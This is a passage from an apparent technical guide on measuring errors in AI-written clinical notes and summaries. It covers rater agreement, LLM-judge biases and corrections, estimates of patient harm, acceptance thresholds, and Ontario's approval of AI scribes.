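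Testers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their verdicts. In *FaithBench*, first-round agreement was as low as 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose considerably after discussion. Seethakantha and colleagues used blinding, two independent raters and adjudication for their main results, but they give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how many of the errors the raters disagreed on.

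### Cohen's kappa

When errors are rare, two raters will agree on most outputs even if they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check 100 notes.

| | Second rater flags the note | Second rater passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags the note | 5 | 5 |
| First rater passes it | 5 | 85 |

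The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 notes. Each flags 10% of the notes, so by chance they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had flagged half the notes and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Two clinicians judged 250 possible omissions from Lin and colleagues' tool and 250 from a language model. They agreed on 72.0% of the tool's suggestions and 73.6% of the language model's, but kappa was about 0.43 for the tool's and only 0.18 for the language model's. The clinicians rejected most of the language model's suggestions, so much of their agreement on those could have been chance.

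Kappa is undefined when no rater finds an error. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a clinician and a model judge both passed all 30 outputs they checked for hallucinations, so chance agreement was 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Testers whose systems make few errors should publish the full table of counts and include some outputs with known errors. The known errors also let them measure how many errors the raters miss.

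### How well do experts agree?

Clinicians in *VeriFact* (2025) checked individual claims from AI-written summaries against patients' records and agreed on 88.5% of them. Most of this agreement came from claims that the records supported. For the other labels, agreement was 31% to 51% across the types of text tested. Bao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters) of 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when they added a category for questionable ones, both after discussion.

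Experts find it even harder to agree on the type of error. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), physicians' classifications of hallucinations scored 0.27 on an overlap index from 0 to 1, and their ratings of clinical risk scored 0.35. One of three physicians noticed that a summary left out the patient's gastric bypass surgery, a crucial clue to the diagnosis. The other two marked different problems, including the timing of the patient's visits.

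Raters often agree less about omissions, because they have to judge whether something matters as well as whether it is missing. Lin and colleagues' clinicians reached a kappa of 0.65 on how far a summary reflected a given sentence, but 0.43 on whether a possible omission mattered. Bedi and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference between hallucinations and omissions. On three collections of documents, their clinicians' kappa for hallucinations was 0.79, 0.42 and 0.79. Their published counts give about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.74 for omissions, though the last figure rests on four omissions per rater. Agreement was probably easier because these clinicians rated the source one sentence at a time, and many of the sentences were obviously unimportant.

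Even when two raters agree, they may be wrong. Lin and colleagues had a third person, who didn't know the earlier verdicts, review 58 sentences on which both clinicians had rejected a model's label. The third person agreed with the model's label on 26 of them.

### Model judges and their biases

Some model judges give the whole output one verdict or score, while others check each claim separately. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* describes a commercial judge that checks summaries of customer calls claim by claim and gives a reason for each verdict. To check completeness, the judge generates questions from the instructions and the transcript, then records whether the summary addresses them.

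The choice of judge can change the result even if the prompt stays the same. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gave three models identical instructions for labelling the treatment advice in answers. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. In one category they agreed on nearly every answer, but only because all three rarely used the label.

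Model judges can also respond to things other than correctness. They tend to rate longer answers higher, which look more thorough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes length and style among the factors that may influence a verdict. A judge may also pass confident wording more readily, accepting "the cough is viral" over "the cough is probably viral" even when the doctor said "probably".

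Judges may also favour models from their own family. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, warn that a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it assesses. But a judge can still underrate a model from its own family. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a Gemma model judge biology answers from an older Gemma model and a Qwen model. The older Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge scored it 11.5 points below Qwen. A judge from an unrelated company scored it 12.7 points below.

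A hospital can test for these biases with matched outputs. It can pad a note with harmless sentences, remove a hedge, or give the same notes to a judge from another model family. If the padding changes the verdict, the judge is unsuitable for comparing wordy and terse systems.

### FaithBench and later tests

In *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues tested detectors on hard cases, using ten models' summaries of articles on which popular detectors often disagreed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it clears, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector, a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%. HHEM-2.1, a classifier from Vectara, where several of the researchers worked, scored 56%.

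Those scores are a poor guide to how judges perform on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the easy cases. Later judges have also done much better on the same benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for o3-mini-high and 79.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored only 56% with a plain prompt, so its improvement probably came from the new prompt. That prompt includes hallucinations that people have already marked in other summaries of the same article, and a hospital has no such examples for a new consultation.

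### Judges find false claims more easily than missing ones

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, provide the clearest evidence on omissions. They built 500 pairs of medical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for an error in one of them, which was either a missing fact from the consultation or a false or altered statement. They tested eight judge designs, varying what the judge checked, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

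The table shows how often three of these judges rated the flawed note below its correct version, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Judge | False or altered statement | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, answers yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Checks support and completeness, answers yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Checks support and completeness, scores from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

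In real use, a judge has no correct version of the note to compare against, which makes the task harder. The second judge in the table flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The judge that Fox and colleagues' company runs in production was also weak on omissions, scoring 0.89 on false statements and 0.52 on missing facts.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Performance improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even so, one version caught only 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, while another caught only 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Fox and colleagues set the rules for flagging a note after seeing the results, so performance on new notes could be worse.

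The eight designs ran with reasoning switched off, to save time and money, so the results may understate what current models can do. A judge from another model family caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while wrongly flagging under 4% of complete ones. It was still much better at catching false statements.

Written definitions seem to help models as much as people. When two models rated the severity of missing details without a rubric, their kappa was 0.18. Kappa was 0.66 with a rubric, but that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of details.

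### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty outputs (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sound ones (its specificity). If 40 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the judge catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 sound ones. These 80 flags give a raw fault rate of 8%, which is twice the true rate, and most of them are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

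true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

The correction is valid only if the human verdicts used to check the judge are right and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs. The judge must also do better than guessing, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. Fox and colleagues' second judge did only slightly better, flagging 40.3% of notes with omissions and 31.8% of complete ones. The denominator is therefore 0.085, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the corrected rate by about 12 points.

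Testers also need to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 2,000 outputs. If its sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2.4% to 5.6%. If they were estimated from human checks of 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 9%. Checking 1,000 sound outputs instead of 100 would narrow it to between 1.6% and 6.4%. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so extra human checks are most useful on sound outputs.

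At a 4% error rate, testers would have to check about 2,500 outputs to find 100 faulty ones. They can plant errors instead, but they will overestimate the judge's sensitivity if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

### When the outputs change

Rogan and Gladen's formula still works if the new system makes more or fewer errors, as long as the judge is equally good at recognising them. *Frame In, Frame Out* corrected its counts differently, using the shares of flagged and unflagged summaries that experts considered framed. Those shares depend on how common the problem is. For the judge above, 40% of flagged outputs and about 0.9% of unflagged ones are faulty. If the next version of the software made errors in 20% of its outputs, the judge would flag 20% of all outputs. Applying the old shares would then give an estimate of about 9%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula would give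 the correct 20%.

The formula fails when the judge does better or worse on the new outputs than on those used to check it. Suppose testers checked the judge on short notes, where it clears 95% of sound ones, then used it on long notes, where it clears only 92%. If the true error rate were 4%, the judge would flag about 10.9% of the long notes, and the formula would give a corrected rate of 7.8%.

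Comparing two systems is riskier, because the judge may be better at assessing one of them. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's. Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates made an already wrong comparison worse. It put Gemma 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, although Gemma was actually ahead. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each system and reporting the difference.

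### Combining human and automated ratings

In newer methods, people rate a random sample of the outputs under test, and the automated judge rates both that sample and a much larger set. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average overcount in the sample and subtracts it from the judge's rate on the larger set. For example, suppose the judge flags 8.0% of 10,000 notes, and in a sample of 500 it flags 8.4% while clinicians find errors in 4.2%. The overcount is 4.2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 3.8%.

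PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ at 0, the method ignores the judge. With λ at 1, it is the same as PPI.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as possible for yes-or-no verdicts. The table applies the published variance formulas to the example judge, with a true error rate of 4%, 500 human-rated notes and a very large number of automated ratings.

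| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points | Can testers reuse human ratings from a system with a different error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | ±1.7 | No |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±2.7 | Yes, if the judge's own error rates stay the same |
| PPI | ±2.0 | No |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 | No |

With this judge, Rogan and Gladen's formula and plain PPI both give less precise estimates than human ratings alone. With PPI++, 500 human ratings give an estimate as precise as about 700 would without the judge. If the judge cleared 99% of sound notes instead of 95%, that figure would rise to about 1,250, so a hospital that wants more from its judge should reduce false alarms first. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. With their method, none of the seven judges they tested there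 would have given a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, although a judge on an easier benchmark did.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because testers can reuse old human ratings when the error rate changes, whereas Fiedler prefers PPI++ with fresh ratings for each system. For deciding whether to release one system, fresh ratings seem better, because a few hundred are affordable and the hospital doesn't have to assume that the judge behaves as it did before. The sample must be random, because clinicians who read only the flagged notes won't discover what the judge missed.

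Sudjianto and colleagues propose a method that suits judges that return a score instead of a verdict. They use human ratings to convert each score into a probability that people would accept the output, then calculate which verdicts remain plausible at a chosen level of confidence. A hospital could send a note to a clinician whenever both "sound" and "faulty" remained plausible.

None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human ratings. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. In Bedi and colleagues' study, unaided clinicians caught about half of the omissions. If a hospital's raters miss half of the faulty notes, a corrected estimate that 4% of notes are faulty means the true rate is about 8%, and collecting more automated ratings won't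 close that gap.

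## How are error rates turned into estimates of harm?

Two studies of AI-written medical notes report very different error rates. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of summaries and omissions in 47%. A hospital that copied the first pair of figures into its risk assessment would worry far less than one that copied the second.

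Most of the apparent conflict between the two pairs of figures comes from their different denominators. The choice of model doesn't explain it, because both pairs come from versions of GPT-4 released in June 2023. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which did worse, at 64% and 50%.

### Per sentence and per note

Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinated sentences by all 12,999 sentences in the notes, and the omitted sentences by all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one error. An average note in the first study had 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

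1 − 0.9853²⁹ = 35%

Errors cluster. One of Asgari and colleagues' 18 experiments, in which the model broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences in just 25 notes. Even if each of the remaining 137 were in a separate note, at most 36% of all the notes could contain one, so the true share is probably below 35%.

Errors per document are easier to compare, because they don't depend on how the errors cluster.

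| | Primary care notes (Asgari and colleagues) | Emergency department summaries (Williams and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 450 | 100 |
| Source | Transcript of a consultation | Doctor's written note |
| Published hallucination rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Hallucinations per document | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Published omission rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 47% of summaries |
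| Omissions per document | 3.8 | 0.64 |

The two hallucination counts are nearly the same, and two adjustments bring them closer. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations in the emergency summaries filled in details that privacy software had removed from the notes, which wouldn't happen with an intact record. Williams and colleagues also listed 10 statements that contradicted the source as "inaccuracies", whereas Asgari and colleagues counted contradictions as hallucinations. Excluding the 15 and adding the 10 gives 0.43 hallucinations per emergency summary. The match is this close partly by luck, since the tasks and raters differed, but the two counts conflict little.

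Asgari and colleagues reported a lower omission rate than Williams and colleagues did for emergency summaries, but found more omissions per document. The transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, so Asgari and colleagues' rate of 3.45% means almost four omissions per note, six times as many as in the emergency summaries. Their doctors checked every sentence of a conversation, while Williams and colleagues' reviewers checked ten aspects of each visit, such as allergies and test results. Checking every sentence would probably find more omissions even in identical documents.

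Reviews of the field can easily mix these units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so much of that range may reflect the choice of unit.

The 1.47% is also an average across 18 experiments, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so it isn't the rate of any one system. With the same model, the number of hallucinations in 25 notes ranged from 3 to 54 depending on the instructions and the steps around them, so a hospital needs the rate for the set-up it will use.

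*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on current products. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. AI models then searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and tried to refute each error they found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The researchers estimate that the surviving findings represent about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 37% of notes would have contained at least one, so these errors clustered too.

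Their result depends heavily on the standard of proof. When they reviewed a sample of the notes again under other standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital that quotes a rate per note should therefore say what the rate counts and how strictly the raters judged.

### Severity scales

Most errors in notes harm nobody, so testers grade them before estimating harm. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. They rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major.

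The paper's conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm may be true of a single error, but a patient was more likely to be exposed to a major omission than to a major hallucination. The notes contained nine times as many omissions as hallucinations overall, and 286 major omissions compared with 84 major hallucinations.

Classing errors only as major or minor also puts an unnecessary blood test in the same class as a death. Kim, Jeong and colleagues use a finer scale for medical hallucinations, from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic), adapted from Asgari and colleagues. Asgari and colleagues' own scale has five levels of consequence and takes the number of patients into account, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". Their paper uses "major" for both errors and consequences, and a major error need not have a major consequence.

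Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, tried a scale from 0 to 5 in ordinary clinics. In 2024, doctors at the University of California, Davis rated 356 AI drafts of notes on their own patients. A score of 0 meant negligible risk, and 5 meant a potential for serious and imminent harm. The doctors gave these scores, among others:

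| Score | Error in the draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | Left out a discussion of a supplement |
| 2 | Reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram |
| 3 | Recorded a history of osteoporosis without evidence |
| 4 | Said wrongly that the patient had diabetes |
| 5 | Left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Each doctor used personal judgement, so another hospital's doctors might have scored the same errors differently.

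Williams and colleagues had one emergency physician score the potential harm of GPT-4's errors from 0 to 7, where 4 meant permanent harm and 7 meant death. The average was 0.57, and only three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled a gap left by the privacy software by attributing a patient's symptoms to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

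An average is a poor way to report severity scores, because they rank outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. On a scale where death scores 7 and mild anxiety scores 1, an average gives one death the same weight as seven cases of mild anxiety. A risk assessment should give the number of errors at each severity level, or at least the number above a stated level.

Graders also differ in strictness. One physician regraded 20 of the errors in Fox and colleagues' study and gave four of them a higher grade than the automated grading had, and none a lower one. A second clinician, who saw different errors, tended to grade lower than the automated grading. If the line between serious and minor errors matters to the result, two people should grade every error near that line.

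### From errors to harmful events

A severity grade describes what an error could do if nobody corrected it. To estimate how often harm will happen, the hospital has to multiply four terms:

harmful events = uses × chance of a serious error × chance that review misses it × chance that an uncorrected error causes harm

Suppose a hospital's software writes 10,000 notes a year and 2% of them contain a serious error, which makes 200 notes. The doctors who sign the notes miss the error in 40% of those, so 80 go into the record uncorrected. If 5% of the uncorrected errors harm a patient, the software contributes to 4 harmful events a year. (In ISO 14971's terms, the 2% is P1, and the last two chances multiplied together are P2.)

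The terms must all use the same definition of a serious error, so a wider definition requires a lower chance of harm per error. If the hospital replaced its 2% with the 42% from the emergency summaries and changed nothing else, it would estimate 84 harmful events a year. That would be too high, because most of those hallucinations were trivial and far fewer than 5% of them would hurt anyone.

Asgari and colleagues' risk assessment combines the likelihood that an error appears in a note with the harm the error could cause. It leaves out the chance that the error goes uncorrected and the chance that an uncorrected error causes harm. The assessment is useful for comparing prompts, where the doctors and patients stay the same. It would be much too high as a forecast of injuries, because it treats both chances as certainties.

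### Stating the unit

The UK toolkit doesn't set a period or number of uses for its likelihood levels, so a team has to choose its own. In the example, the chance that any one note leads to harm is 2% × 40% × 5%, or 0.04%. The chance of at least one harmful event in n notes is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)ⁿ

| Period | Notes | Chance of at least one harmful event | Level in the UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
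| One note | 1 | 0.04% | Rare |
| One week | 192 | 7% | Unlikely |
| One month | 833 | 28% | Possible |
| One quarter | 2,500 | 63% | Likely |
| One year | 10,000 | 98% | Almost certain |

The same software, with the same doctors and patients, can therefore have any of the five likelihood levels. Since the toolkit multiplies likelihood by impact, a risk with the top impact score of 5 could score anywhere from 5 to 25. A team could get a low score by using a short period, either deliberately or by accident.

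A year is a sensible default period, because managers budget and review by the year. But the yearly probability of at least one harmful event is no longer informative once harm is nearly certain. If the hospital halved its error rate, the expected number of harmful events would fall from 4 to 2, but the chance of at least one would fall only from 98% to 86%, and the risk would still be rated "almost certain". The assessment should therefore also include the expected number, which shows the improvement.

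A complete risk assessment entry might read: "Over 12 months and 10,000 notes, after review by the signing doctor, we expect about 4 patients to need extra treatment because of an error in a note." This includes the period, the number of uses, the safeguards and the severity of harm. If the hospital later doubles its use of the software, anyone can update the figure.

### How often do professionals catch the errors?

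The example assumes that doctors miss 40% of serious errors, but there is little evidence for that or any other figure. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight remained. That is encouraging, but a language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often looks wrong on the page.

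Some errors should still be easy to catch. Fox and colleagues found that two of three AI scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, when no examination could have taken place.

Omissions are harder to catch. In a small study by Bedi and colleagues, unaided clinicians missed about half of them, even though they were looking for omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. Doctors in the simulations that *For the record* describes took 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Reviewing 10,000 notes a year at 11.4 minutes each would take 1,900 hours, and few hospitals would spend that long checking software they bought to save time. Clinicians in a busy clinic therefore probably miss more than half of omissions.

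Doctors catch some types of error more often than others, so a single miss rate can hide which type causes the most harm. Suppose half of the 200 serious errors are hallucinations and half are omissions, and doctors miss 20% of the hallucinations and 60% of the omissions. The overall miss rate is still 40% and the total is still 4 harmful events, but 3 of them come from omissions, so eliminating hallucinations would prevent only 1.

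In Taylor and colleagues' data, the average share of AI-written words that individual doctors changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no changes. An unedited note may have been correct, so this isn't the rate at which doctors missed errors. But if serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record with an uncorrected serious error.

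The 5.3% from the same study can understate the chance of a serious error. The doctors who rated the drafts were also the people who would normally review them, so the figure counts only errors they noticed. If they noticed 60% of the serious errors, the true rate was nearer 9%, and about 3.5% of notes had a serious error that the doctor missed. Multiplying 5.3% by a 40% miss rate would give only 2.1%. The formula needs an error rate measured by someone who checks more thoroughly than the signing doctor.

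### Errors copied into later records

In the formula, each uncorrected error has one chance to cause harm, but many people read a medical record. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a patient who found wrong information in her record. Her doctor hadn't meant to add it and hadn't caught it before finalising the chart. According to the article, a wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record for years as the record passes between specialists.

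One anecdote can't show how often AI errors are copied into later notes, and nobody seems to have published a rate. Copying itself is common in some hospitals. Bedi and colleagues describe one collection of discharge records as heavy in copied text, and about 19% of the sentences their software flagged as missing from summaries of those records repeated something it had already flagged.

Copying could greatly increase the estimate. If five doctors in turn rely on the same uncorrected error, with a 5% chance of harm each time, the total chance of harm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The 80 uncorrected errors would then lead to about 18 harmful events instead of 4, though some would happen years later. A later doctor might also spot the mistake, which would lower the figure.

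Later readers seem at least as likely to miss an error in a filed summary as to catch it. Drawing on experience in policing and safeguarding, Hopkins argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that the next reader tends to start from the summary and not go back to the source. If another AI tool later summarises the record, the error becomes part of the source, so a groundedness check would pass it.

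### Giving a range

The hospital knows the number of notes from its appointment records and can measure the chance of a serious error by testing the software. The other two terms are usually guesses, and the last is the least reliable. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Even large trials may reveal little about how often errors cause harm. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to three groups, two of which used AI scribes. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial covered 48,349 visits with a scribe but collected reports of errors by survey and didn't audit the notes. At a harm rate of 0.04% per note, that many visits would produce about 19 harmful events. Researchers would have to find them among all the other things that go wrong for patients and trace each one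 to a sentence in a note.

The chance of harm also depends on the patient's situation. An invented drug allergy usually just leads to a different prescription. But Fox and colleagues describe a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. In a suspected heart attack, that error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin the patient urgently needs.

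A single figure of 4 events a year is misleadingly precise because the inputs are so uncertain. The table gives a plausible range for each term, using illustrative values.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 1% | 2% | 4% | Tests of the software |
| Chance that review misses it | 20% | 40% | 80% | A few small studies |
| Chance that an uncorrected error causes harm | 1% | 5% | 25% | Clinicians' judgement |

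Multiplying the three low values gives 0.2 harmful events a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives 80. That range is too wide, because all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. The low and high values differ from the middle ones by factors of 2, 2 and 5. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the terms are independent and each is lognormal (spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale), the combined factor is

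exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 6.6

Dividing and multiplying 4 by 6.6 then gives a 90% range of about 0.6 to 26 harmful events a year. On the UK scale, the chance of at least one event in a year could be anything from "possible" to "almost certain".

The same formula can be used to find where better evidence would help most. If the hospital knew the software's error rate exactly, the range would narrow only slightly, to between 0.7 and 23. If it knew the chance of harm exactly, the range would narrow to between 1.5 and 11. Testing more notes is therefore a poor way to improve this estimate, although it may be the easiest.

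The hospital can narrow its estimate of the chance of harm by working through one scenario at a time. For a missing penicillin allergy, it can look up how often doctors prescribe penicillins and how often its pharmacists stop a prescription because of an allergy. Using these figures is better than asking a committee to pick a number between 1% and 25%, though they won't give the exact chance of a reaction.

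Corrections usually aren't recorded, so an organisation can't distinguish a reliable tool from one whose mistakes its staff keep fixing. Hopkins suggests keeping the AI draft beside the signed version and logging substantial corrections, which would show what reviewers catch. Finding what they miss requires someone else to check a random sample of signed notes against the transcripts. The share of signed notes with a serious error equals the error rate multiplied by the miss rate, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate the two separately. In the example, that share would be 0.8%.

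The hospital should make the same estimate for the notes its doctors write without AI, because some of the 4 harmful events would have happened anyway. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for a company that makes scribe software, say that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do. They base this on an earlier study's count of errors in human-written notes, which is weak evidence because different raters did the counting. In their own comparison, the AI notes had slightly fewer hallucinations than clinicians' notes but more omissions. If reviewers miss more omissions than hallucinations, AI notes like these could contain fewer false statements than doctors' notes and still cause more harm.

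## What error rate is acceptable, and how much testing shows it?

The estimate of harm also works in reverse. Suppose a hospital will accept at most one harmful event a year from 10,000 AI-written notes. If doctors miss 40% of serious errors and 5% of the missed errors harm a patient, the highest acceptable rate of serious errors is

1 / (10,000 × 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.5%

or one note in 200. If doctors miss 80% and a quarter of those errors cause harm, it is 0.05%, or one note in 2,000. The stricter figure takes about ten times as much testing to demonstrate, so the hospital has to choose before it plans the test.

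### Absolute and comparative thresholds

One of the two kinds of threshold that Singapore's IMDA describes is a "hard gate", an absolute limit for errors that could cause severe or irreversible harm. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, the limit is zero failures on the test set, so the developer has to correct every known failure and test again. IMDA warns that a system may pass and still fail in unusual cases. Sometimes a regulation sets the limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 95% for a fraud detection system.

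Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the system with something else. Each comparison has a weakness.

| Compared with | Requirement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People doing the same work | No more errors than they make | Somebody has to measure their errors in the same way |
| Rival tools | At least average | All the rivals may be poor |
| The underlying model | No less safe than the model alone | The model alone may never have done this task |
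| The previous version | No worse than before | Small losses add up over several updates |
| A quick trial run | A level that looks realistic | The system helps to set its own pass mark |

For note-writing software, the most relevant comparison is with people, because the alternative to an AI note is usually a doctor's note. But this comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose 3% of doctors' notes and 2% of AI notes contain a serious error. With 300 notes of each kind, testers would expect to find serious errors in nine doctors' notes and six AI notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 3,800 notes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

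Comparing each version only with the one before it is risky. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse, four updates can take the error rate from 2% to 4%. The hospital should also compare each new version with the one it originally approved.

An organisation can use both kinds of threshold. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. A chatbot tested on all of them could pass with 80 unsafe responses. But a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score. A hospital could set an absolute limit for omitted allergies and compare the overall error rate with that of its doctors.

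### Changing the threshold after a test

Fixing a threshold before testing stops anyone from moving it to suit the results, but the threshold may still be wrong. A system with 99% accuracy may pass even though the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. Testers should read the failures before deciding whether to tighten or relax the threshold. IMDA asks for evidence and a written record in either case.

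Repeating a test until the system passes has much the same effect as relaxing the threshold. Suppose software passes if it produces 300 notes with no serious errors, and its true rate of such errors is 1% of notes. It has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. Testers should therefore report every attempt. If the developer corrects the software between attempts, the next test needs new cases, because passing the old ones may show only that the developer corrected those particular mistakes.

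### Ontario's 20 approved AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved AI scribes for doctors and other clinicians even though its test had revealed serious errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them. Vendors first declared that they met a list of requirements. Supply Ontario then gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

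| Error | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content, such as a blood test or "no masses found" | 9 |
| Missed mental health details across both tests | 6 |

Every approved vendor made at least one of these errors. Omission was the most common if we count the vendors that had one in at least one test. It looks like the rarest in the audit's summary chart, which gives the figure for incomplete information as 6 of 20.

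The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points available (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so an average vendor would still have passed with a zero for accuracy.

The vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. If an error appeared in half of all runs, a vendor that made five notes from the same recording would have a 97% chance of getting at least one without it. The Auditor General presents this as a risk and doesn't report that any vendor did it.

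She recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias controls, setting minimum scores for each, holding live demonstrations, and requiring a feature that makes clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario rejected the extra weight, arguing that the mandatory and technical criteria already gave these matters enough. A mandatory requirement can be stronger than any weighting, but only if somebody checks it, and here the vendors vouched for their own compliance. Supply Ontario accepted minimum scores, although in its reply it cited only security and privacy as reasons.

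The government also objected, through Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement. He said that the errors arose in testing and not in real use, that doctors make the final decisions, and that the tools save them about five hours a week (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026). The auditor, Shelley Spence, replied that the tools are in use, including by her own doctor (CHCH, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*).

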